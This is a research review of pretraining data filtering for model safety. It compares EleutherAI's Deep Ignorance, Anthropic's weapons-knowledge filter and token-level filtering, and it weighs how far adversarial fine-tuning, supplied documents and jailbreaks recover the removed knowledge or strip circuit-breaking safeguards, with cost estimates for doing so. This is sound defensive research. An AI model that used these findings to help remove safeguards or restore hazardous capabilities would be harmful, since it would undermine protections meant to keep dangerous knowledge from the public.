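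Maini and colleagues tried to make the base model itself safer. They had one language model score a sample of web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then used classifiers that needed less compute to score the rest. They rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks and context while keeping the useful facts. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then used those conversations to write educational articles about why the behaviour was wrong. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages, so that during generation a search procedure could avoid any continuation that made the tag likely.

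The base model trained this way completed 11% of the harmful texts, compared with 44% for the ordinary one. The researchers then gave both models the usual instruction and safety training, after which both complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference came back when they fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems, with the ordinary model's compliance rate rising to 38.8%.

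Filtering alone did worse than no intervention. A model trained only on documents with a score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time after the same mathematics training. Adding the rewritten documents lowered this to 33.6%, then adding refusal conversations lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%. With the warning tags and the search procedure, the rate fell to about 8%. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it produced the smallest drop of the three kinds of text, about 5 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the rewritten documents.

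*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for base models. The researchers trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the safety material, starting at the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60%, and the fourth trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the 20% and 60% models were the safest base models and the safe-only model was the least safe. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because all five researchers also worked on *Safety Pretraining*. The experiment also doesn't show that filtering made the base model worse, because it compared the safe-only model with models that had received extra safety material, not with an unfiltered one.

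These results are compatible with the earlier toxicity studies, which measured different behaviour. Removing abusive text makes a base model write less abuse, but it does not add examples of people refusing harmful requests, which seem to be what reduces compliance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with this. It improved behaviour by adding synthetic text to existing training data, and says that the method does not obviously require filtering the existing data.

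### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to conflict with EleutherAI's success in filtering biology, because they show that removing harmful text can leave a model no safer. EleutherAI's explanation is that scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. A propensity, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, does not depend on precise facts, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere in the training data.

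Post-training made OLMo models refuse far more often but hardly changed their measured knowledge. EleutherAI tested OLMo 2 7B on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, and got 67.3% for the base model and 66.4% for the post-trained version. In the refusal experiments on the same model family, post-training took the models from little refusal to almost complete refusal.

EleutherAI tested its explanation on two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*. Without any attack, the ordinary model scored 0.16 for harmful compliance and the filtered one scored 0. After adversarial fine-tuning, they scored 0.55 and 0.56 respectively. The filtered model was also easier to jailbreak with prompts. *Safety Pretraining* had found that filtered models kept most of their good behaviour after harmless training in mathematics, but they lost that protection when the training was intended to remove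 it.

The name of the "filtered" model's published file indicates that its training data also included rewritten documents, refusals and warning tags, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. In one respect this strengthens the result, since even these measures combined with filtering gave no lasting protection. But both models had only 1.7 billion parameters, whereas the biology experiments used models about four times as large and a different measure of success.

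The claim about a small subset of documents also needs qualifying. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2 scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. EleutherAI's stronger biology filter removed nearly twice that share of its pretraining documents. The datasets differ and the biology filter was deliberately broad, but these figures are not evidence that toxic documents are the more common kind.

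The effect of filtering probably depends more on how easily other documents can replace the ones removed. A specific laboratory result may appear in only a few papers, and general biology texts won't supply it. Abusive language varies little between documents, and novels, court reports and arguments about sport all contain some. Willingness to comply is harder still to remove, because every answered question in the data teaches a model that answers follow questions.

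The most direct evidence against EleutherAI's explanation would be a model that resisted adversarial fine-tuning towards abuse about as well as the biology-filtered models resisted relearning biology, when its training differed only in the removal of abusive text. It would also count against the explanation if filtering failed to keep out precise facts that appear in very few documents, even after the developer had removed all of those documents.

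A good experiment would also separate precision from rarity, which the explanation combines. Researchers could invent facts and habits of speech, put each into either ten documents or ten thousand, and run the same imperfect filter on them all. If only rarity matters, the filter should work about equally well on rare facts and rare habits. If precision matters separately, the filter should work better on facts than on equally common habits.

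Some abilities don't fall clearly into either category. Writing a persuasive fraudulent email takes little specialist knowledge, while finding a flaw in software takes particular facts and general programming skill. EleutherAI tested neither, and its explanation doesn't clearly predict the result for an ability that a model can piece together from ordinary, harmless documents.

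## How much hazardous knowledge does filtering keep out?

*Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI published in August 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the most detailed public answer. Its filtered models did about as well as guessing on one test, but kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on another. Filtering also worked in two other experiments, one by Anthropic and one that filtered individual words, but all three studies used models far smaller than the best open ones.

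### The *Deep Ignorance* filter, step by step

EleutherAI used 24,453 scientific papers as examples of what its filter should remove. The papers had been collected for WMDP-Bio as sources of biothreat proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless biology that researchers test for in place of truly dangerous facts. EleutherAI used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

EleutherAI had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B go through 15,231 of the proxy papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. EleutherAI kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the two collections, which left 6,178 terms.

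A program then searches every training document for these terms. It keeps the documents that contain fewer than two, which make up more than 90% of the total. This search runs on ordinary processors and costs almost nothing.

The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that EleutherAI trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The proxy examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear elsewhere on the web, so EleutherAI also trained the classifier on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier splits a long document into chunks and estimates the probability that each one contains proxy knowledge. If the estimate for any chunk is above 0.0105, or about 1%, the program removes the whole document. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents.

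EleutherAI's strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. The weak filter uses the classifier only in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%. EleutherAI replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same.

On labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxies. It would probably catch a smaller share on the open web, because many of the test documents came from the same collection of papers as the list or were rewritten versions of those papers. The training data was also an English-language corpus, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across many languages as an unsolved problem.

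The full pipeline added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the full pipeline's extra computation went to generating synthetic examples for the classifier, and that amount need not grow with the size of the model. The added computation is therefore a poor reason for a developer not to filter.

### Testing a model that was never taught to answer

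EleutherAI trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. It did no separate instruction tuning, so the results apply directly to base models. Its mid-training mix had an unusually large share of science, which made the unfiltered model a demanding comparison.

A base model may ramble when asked a question, so researchers usually measure its probabilities instead of reading its replies. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt contains the question, four options labelled A to D and the word "Answer:". The letter the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The model doesn't need to follow instructions and can't refuse. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

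A score on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark partly measures test-taking skill, because people who know no biology can do well on it. EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and that three large models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. It removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, leaving 868. EleutherAI's model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

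A fill-in test, which researchers call a cloze test, takes the options away. The prompt contains only the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. A long answer has a lower total probability simply because it has more tokens, so the program corrects for length. One common way to write the score of an answer *a* with *n* tokens is

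score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | question, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model never sees two options together, so it can't compare them. EleutherAI dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

The table shows the results alongside scores for general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The last column averages MMLU with tests of everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag).

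| Model | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | n/a |

On the cloze test, the filtered models scored within two percentage points of guessing. On multiple choice, they scored 9 to 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing and the weak filter removed half.

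### Why the two tests disagree

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers. General biology may be enough to rule out an implausible option, and some clues probably remain, because EleutherAI removed only the questions that all three models had guessed correctly. In a side experiment, EleutherAI also trained a filtered model on rewritten papers full of false biology, expecting this to suppress proxy knowledge further. It found no clear benefit, and scores often rose. EleutherAI suspects that the text made the model more familiar with biological language, and so better at exploiting clues in the tests.

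The cloze test has the opposite weakness, because a model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat EleutherAI's unfiltered model by about nine points on multiple choice, yet the two scored 36.2% and 36.3% on cloze. The cloze test evidently misses some of a model's knowledge, so a score at chance doesn't prove that the model has none. The multiple-choice score is the more cautious guide for deciding whether to release weights, since it is less likely to miss knowledge.

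EleutherAI also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam questions. It trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on proxy biology, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so the filtered model scored lower because it knew less biology, not because it lacked practice with the format.

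### What filtering cost, and what the tests left out

The general scores changed little. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model at 51.9% on LAMBADA, so most of that gain may not be real. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, but the unfiltered model's MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between the same two tables, so small differences mean little. EleutherAI was surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and came to see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much.

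That conclusion may not hold for specialists. EleutherAI's separate measure of ordinary biology covers high-school and college questions but leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. Those are also the subjects where the filter is most likely to hurt legitimate users. Someone developing vaccines can't tell from these scores how much less useful the filtered model would be.

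The experiment also gave the filter an advantage that a developer may not have. WMDP-Bio's questions came from the same collection of papers that EleutherAI used to build the keyword list, so the filter's designers had good examples of almost exactly the knowledge the test would cover. A developer trying to remove truly dangerous knowledge would need experts to identify it first, and might overlook whole topics.

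### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The cheapest searched for the names of hazardous things. Another compared how well two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, predicted a document. The two most accurate methods used a language model to judge each document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged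 documents that were harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running Claude on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the smaller model.

Filtering lowered the score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and the 2.9-point drop is a third of that. They found no significant drop in code, prose, natural science or general knowledge. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others.

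Anthropic's drop is much smaller than EleutherAI's in points, but the two are closer as a share of each unfiltered model's lead over guessing. EleutherAI's filters lowered the score on the full WMDP-Bio test, including the easily guessed questions, by 12 to 13 points. Its unfiltered model had scored much further above guessing than Anthropic's, so the filters removed 42% to 46% of its lead, compared with 33% for Anthropic. Some of the remaining difference may reflect the teams' different aims. EleutherAI deliberately removed too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues reported a setting that caused no significant loss elsewhere.

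Chen and colleagues also built a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with Claude, which had been the best detector in the earlier comparison. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to rank the detectors. This is the most useful result for other developers because it shows that a classifier's accuracy alone doesn't establish that a filter works. A developer also has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

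### Filtering words instead of documents

When one sentence of an otherwise harmless article contains hazardous information, a document filter must either remove the whole article or leave the sentence in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. They use GPT-2 to show why fragments matter, since OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases and it could still produce some basic French.

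Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. To label the training text, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to nearby tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels that could process the whole dataset with little compute.

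They tested two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the input.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They divided the computation used to train each filtered model by their estimate of how much an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal.

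Those figures exaggerate the practical difference. Token filtering keeps the model from training on the words that the measurement depends on, so it is bound to score well. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained the largest models to answer questions. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance, although token filtering lowered one score further. The difference was clearer in free-form answers, which Claude graded. Token filtering made answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct, with one reply describing bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect.

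Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly damaged the models' knowledge of biology, and they detected no damage in other subjects. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, it preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also made later safety training easier. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

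Filtering's weak point is labelling. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, the first few extra errors did the most harm. They could partly compensate by removing more text and training larger models, though this also lowered performance elsewhere. They also had labelling help from models much more capable than the ones they were training, which a company training the world's most capable model would not have.

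*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method meant to reduce the effect of labelling errors. The method trains the model on the labelled text but restricts what it learns from that text to a chosen set of weights, which the developer can disable afterwards. In a test on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Biology text that was missed in labelling still mostly changed the chosen weights. Before an open release, the developer would have to delete those weights, because users could re-enable weights that were only disabled.

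### What happens as models grow

The three main experiments differ in subject, size and measure, so the table allows only a rough comparison.

| Experiment | What it removed | Model size | Effect on the removed subject | Side effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Documents on proxy biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 42–50% less lead over guessing on multiple choice; cloze near chance | Up to 1.7 points lower on MMLU |
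| Chen and colleagues | Documents on four kinds of weapons | "Medium" | 33% less lead over guessing | None significant; mathematics noisy |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens or documents | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | Two medical exams near chance | Slightly weaker biology with token filtering |

Only Rathi and Radford measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more than a smaller filtered model, and what the model knows is what matters to someone who wants to misuse it.

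Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give some reason to worry, although they studied quality filters, not hazard filters. They trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens of web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after repeating it many times.

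The larger models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with "The capital of France is Paris". After shuffling, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so a model could learn that they are connected. By the same reasoning, a large model might learn from a scrap of hazardous text that teaches a small model nothing. EleutherAI's keyword list missed about 2% of proxy documents in testing, and those misses could matter more in a model that learns more from each document. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

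Casper and colleagues describe the filtering of gpt-oss, a much larger model, as ineffective. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company filtered out harmful content and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. If several papers repeat a fact, halving the collection will probably leave at least one of them in. EleutherAI notes that OpenAI has not published how much its filter removed or what effect it had. The result therefore counts against that filter, but it can't show that a more thorough one would fail on a model of the same size.

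### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

Even if a filter removed all the hazardous material, a capable model might work out the dangerous knowledge from the rest of biology and chemistry, as scientists originally did. To prevent this, a developer might have to remove so much ordinary science that the model would be of little use to researchers.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) puts part of this objection into mathematical form. Suppose that the safe documents *D*ₛ and the harmful documents *D*ₕ are independent random samples, and that a perfect filter leaves only *D*ₛ for training. The finished weights Θ then depend only on the safe documents, so

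*I*(*D*ₕ; Θ) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This may look like a proof that the model is ignorant, but it means only that the weights contain no trace of that particular sample of harmful documents. The safe data can still support the harmful task. Arithmetic is a simple example: a developer could delete every page containing the sum 4,317 + 2,685, and a model that had learned addition would still get it right.

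How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. A model that understands chemistry can deduce some properties of a compound it has never encountered, but not the outcome of an unpredictable experiment or the small practical adjustments that make a laboratory procedure work. Scientists learned those things by running experiments, which a language model working only from its weights can't do. Filtering should therefore stay effective longer against knowledge that people can get only by experiment.

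The line between hazardous and harmless documents is blurred in practice, because many harmless documents can contain traces of an experiment's result. A review article may mention the result in passing, and a later paper may take it for granted. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models pieced together general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They treat it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. In its work on GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic says that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

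EleutherAI's results are some evidence that models can't easily reconstruct filtered knowledge from what they still know. The weakly filtered model scored almost the same as the unfiltered one on MMLU, yet its general knowledge did not make up for the missing biology. But the test favored the filter, because it measured the probability of each answer immediately after the question and gave the model no chance to reason in steps. Even with that chance, a model that scores 45% on MMLU would probably not have deduced much.

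None of the three main experiments tested whether a filtered model could reconstruct the removed facts when given time to reason at length. The models were also much smaller than current ones. Kimi K2, whose base weights anyone can download, has about 145 times as many total parameters as EleutherAI's models. Meta says it filtered the data for Muse Spark, a more capable model, but that model's high WMDP-Bio score could come from reconstruction, from documents the filter missed, or from biology that Meta never meant to remove.

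Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even if large models could recover the missing knowledge. Such a model would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which would give a provider's monitoring system more text to check. The extra text helps only when the provider hosts the model.

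## Can the missing knowledge be put back after release?

Filtering limits what a model knows at release. After that, anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing subject or give it a document about it. In EleutherAI's experiments, fine-tuning restored the missing biology knowledge slowly and defeated other safeguards much sooner. But filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when a document supplied it. In protein models, researchers have restored filtered abilities for less than $80.

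### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore or add a harmful capability. EleutherAI tested it by training its models on the biothreat proxy papers used to build both the filter and the WMDP-Bio questions, which gave the simulated attacker close to ideal training data. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens.

The filtered models' scores rose during this training but remained well below the unfiltered model's. EleutherAI compared its attack with ten earlier studies of language models with at least a billion parameters, and none had used as many steps or as many different examples. Still, the attack's 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the number used to pretrain each model.

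EleutherAI ran the same attack on unfiltered models protected by circuit-breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a chosen subject. One version also included adversarial training to make the protection harder to undo. Before any tampering, the two methods were about equally effective, with circuit-breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on cloze questions. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking models. EleutherAI also notes that people can consistently undo earlier post-training defences within several hundred steps.

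The likely reason is that circuit-breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks access to it, so an attacker only has to restore the access. An attacker with a filtered model has to teach it the subject. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) supports this view of post-training defences. It tested safeguards built to resist fine-tuning and found that attacks without any fine-tuning succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% when there was no attack. It concludes that robust protection for open weights will require removing the harmful knowledge.

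The two approaches differed even more clearly when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia text. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Most people who fine-tune an open model have legitimate reasons, and they could remove circuit-breaking without knowing it was there, but they are much less likely to teach a model virology by accident.

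The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one. An attack on the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but the same kind of attack failed on cloze questions. EleutherAI suspects that the attack made the models better at using clues in the answer options, as may have happened with the false biology papers.

A more serious challenge is that missing knowledge may not fully explain why the filtered models learned slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that the gap between EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models could shrink or reverse without any change in what either model knew at release. Its runs were much shorter than EleutherAI's, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. But they give developers a reason not to treat the number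 of steps one attack needed as a guarantee, because another attacker may need fewer.

The public announcement overstated these results. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts," but the model's scores rose with further training. Yarin Gal, the senior author, more cautiously called the study a significant stride towards safeguarding open weights.

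### Much faster recovery in smaller models

Two studies that used medicine as a harmless stand-in found that filtered models caught up after far less text. Both measured how well a model predicts medical papers and counted the fine-tuning tokens a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered model that got no extra training.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a model after pretraining. In their largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after unlearning. It took three times as much after masking the medical tokens, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. EleutherAI also filtered documents but found a tenfold advantage.

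In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and trained models of four sizes on the rest. They also tested unlearning on top of the document filter, token filtering by itself, and a new method called suppression. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and unlearning | Document filtering and suppression |
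|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

After document filtering, the largest model caught up in about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. It needed slightly less text than the smallest model, even though it was pretrained on about nine times as much. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

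These figures probably make recovery look easier than it is. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary, phrasing and layout before it has learned many medical facts. The unfiltered model had not specialised in such papers, so its performance was fairly easy to match. EleutherAI's questions test particular facts, which take longer to learn. The studies also used different filters, subjects and model sizes, and the amounts of text differ by a factor of about 3,000, so neither figure is a good general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

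Suppression uses some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. At the largest model size, this increased the fine-tuning needed to restore the missing knowledge more than twentyfold. It did little measurable harm to general ability but some to biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep. Encouragingly, the advantage also grew with model size, while the unlearning method showed no such trend.

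Two million tokens is still less than 1% of what EleutherAI used in its attack, and training a one-billion-parameter model on that much text costs almost nothing. Suppression made recovery much harder than filtering alone did, but nobody has yet shown that it makes recovery expensive.

### Giving the model the missing page

An attacker may not have to train the model. If someone pastes a scientific paper into the prompt, the model can use what the paper contains even if its weights hold none of it. To measure this, EleutherAI used an AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts in a closed-book test and trivial in an open-book test, where they could read the abstract.

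The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models could still do this because EleutherAI removed a set of facts but deliberately kept general reading ability and the rest of science, which a model needs to understand a new paper.

Models with both filtering and circuit-breaking often failed to answer biology questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit-breaking interferes with any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. In other tests too, the combination was more robust than either method alone. A developer that wants to protect a base model could therefore add circuit-breaking before publishing it, and EleutherAI released several models that combine the two methods.

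No tested model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Fine-tuning probably removes the circuit-breaking, and the passage then provides the knowledge that was filtered out. The two defences cover each other's weaknesses only while both are in place, and an attacker with the weights can defeat them one at a time.

The open-book test was easy because each question had a single correct answer and the model was given the relevant passage, a short abstract. Doing well on it doesn't show that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could plan a long project from a large set of papers. But a more capable model would presumably make better use of the same material, so this weakness of data filtering is likely to grow as open models improve.

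### Is good data the real obstacle?

EleutherAI itself says that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. By comparison, EleutherAI did its pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract.

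Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. They describe 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but in EleutherAI's results the filtered models were still behind at that point. But ten times as much training would cost only about $500 at the same prices, so computing costs will not protect a model of this size.

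EleutherAI answers that an attacker also needs good data. Its own attack had already trained on the proxy papers twice, so a longer one would need more papers or more repetition, and a model usually learns less from each repeated pass. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, from which EleutherAI infers that a high-quality fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts.

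One of its experiments gives this argument some support. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on the filtered-out documents that its classifier had scored highest. For the same number of tokens, the models learned noticeably less from these than from the proxy papers, especially as measured by the cloze test. The quality and relevance of the text clearly matter, and a large amount of loosely related biology is a poor substitute for the right papers. EleutherAI also chose not to publish the documents it had removed.

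The $200,000 is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs because it includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and covers subjects other than biology. But the true cost could also be higher, because people who wanted material more dangerous than the WMDP papers would have to recognise it and might be unable to find some of it at all. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it. An experiment on harmless material could measure this by giving teams different budgets to collect text on a filtered subject and comparing the resulting models.

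Collecting the data takes tens of thousands of dollars and a few experts, which is out of reach for most individuals acting alone but not for a well-funded group. If one group shares the text it collects, or fine-tunes a model and uploads the weights, as Jack Morris did with gpt-oss, everyone else gets the result for free. A developer can therefore rely on the difficulty of collecting data only as long as everyone who manages it keeps the result private.

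Skill is becoming less of a barrier too. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this barrier fragile, because AI companies are explicitly trying to automate AI research, and a capable agent could do the engineering for someone who lacks the skill. Tamper resistance would then mostly make tampering more expensive. The argument applies less strongly to collecting data, because an agent can search and sort papers but may not be able to tell which details experts consider important.

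### Kyle O'Brien's reassessment

Kyle O'Brien led the pretraining and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*. By autumn 2026 he had become much more pessimistic, writing that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can still fine-tune them on relevant data or supply that data in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien now worries that its overall picture of filtering was too optimistic because it focused on what the method could do rather than on how it fails.

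He also withdrew an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it. In a 2025 footnote, the team had suggested that supplied text was a limited concern, because a person who could give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly. If the dangerous information is already easy to find, a model that finds and repeats it adds little risk.

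O'Brien says he relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. Unlike a search engine, an agent can read and compare many documents, write and run programs, notice mistakes and try again. He says, for example, that he knows how to code but still benefits enormously from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. The agents are valuable to him because they do the work, though the information they use may be available to him too.

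His experience is good evidence about machine-learning research, where an agent can do nearly the whole task on a computer and check the result. It is weaker evidence about biology, which requires physical materials and practical laboratory skill. An agent can still help with planning and troubleshooting, so the 2025 argument fails at least in part. A fairer test of the marginal risk would give a filtered and an unfiltered agent the same search tools and compare how much each helped people with long, harmless biology tasks. If they helped about equally, filtering would have little value against anyone with an internet connection. EleutherAI's open-book test is a very simple version of this comparison.

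O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models become more capable. He thinks the robust solution is an open model that can neither learn the dangerous subject nor reason about it when someone supplies the information. He believes this needs new science, because scaling up known techniques will not be enough, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in it immediately. He cited Casper and colleagues, who also treat resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an open technical problem. Even a successful method would have a drawback, because a model that could not reason about virology at all would be of little use to people who develop vaccines.

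O'Brien was concerned that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, but some people who replied questioned whether they do. One asked which companies he meant, having seen little about data filtering from open-model developers. The releases discussed earlier partly support these doubts. Meta and OpenAI both mention filtering, but as one of several protections. A base model lacks most of the other protections, so filtering matters more there, regardless of how the developer describes it.

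In another reply, a critic argued that the concern was misplaced, because companies that use filtering as marketing tend to release weak models under the same name as their best ones. O'Brien called this a strong claim and didn't accept it. His counterexample was Moonshot AI, which had said it filtered data for a new Kimi model. He thought the company's results on its own private tests looked weak, yet headlines said it had curbed the model's hacking ability. The critic answered that Moonshot would probably publish weights for a less capable model than the one it was demonstrating. Moonshot had not yet released the weights at the time, and their release should settle the disagreement.

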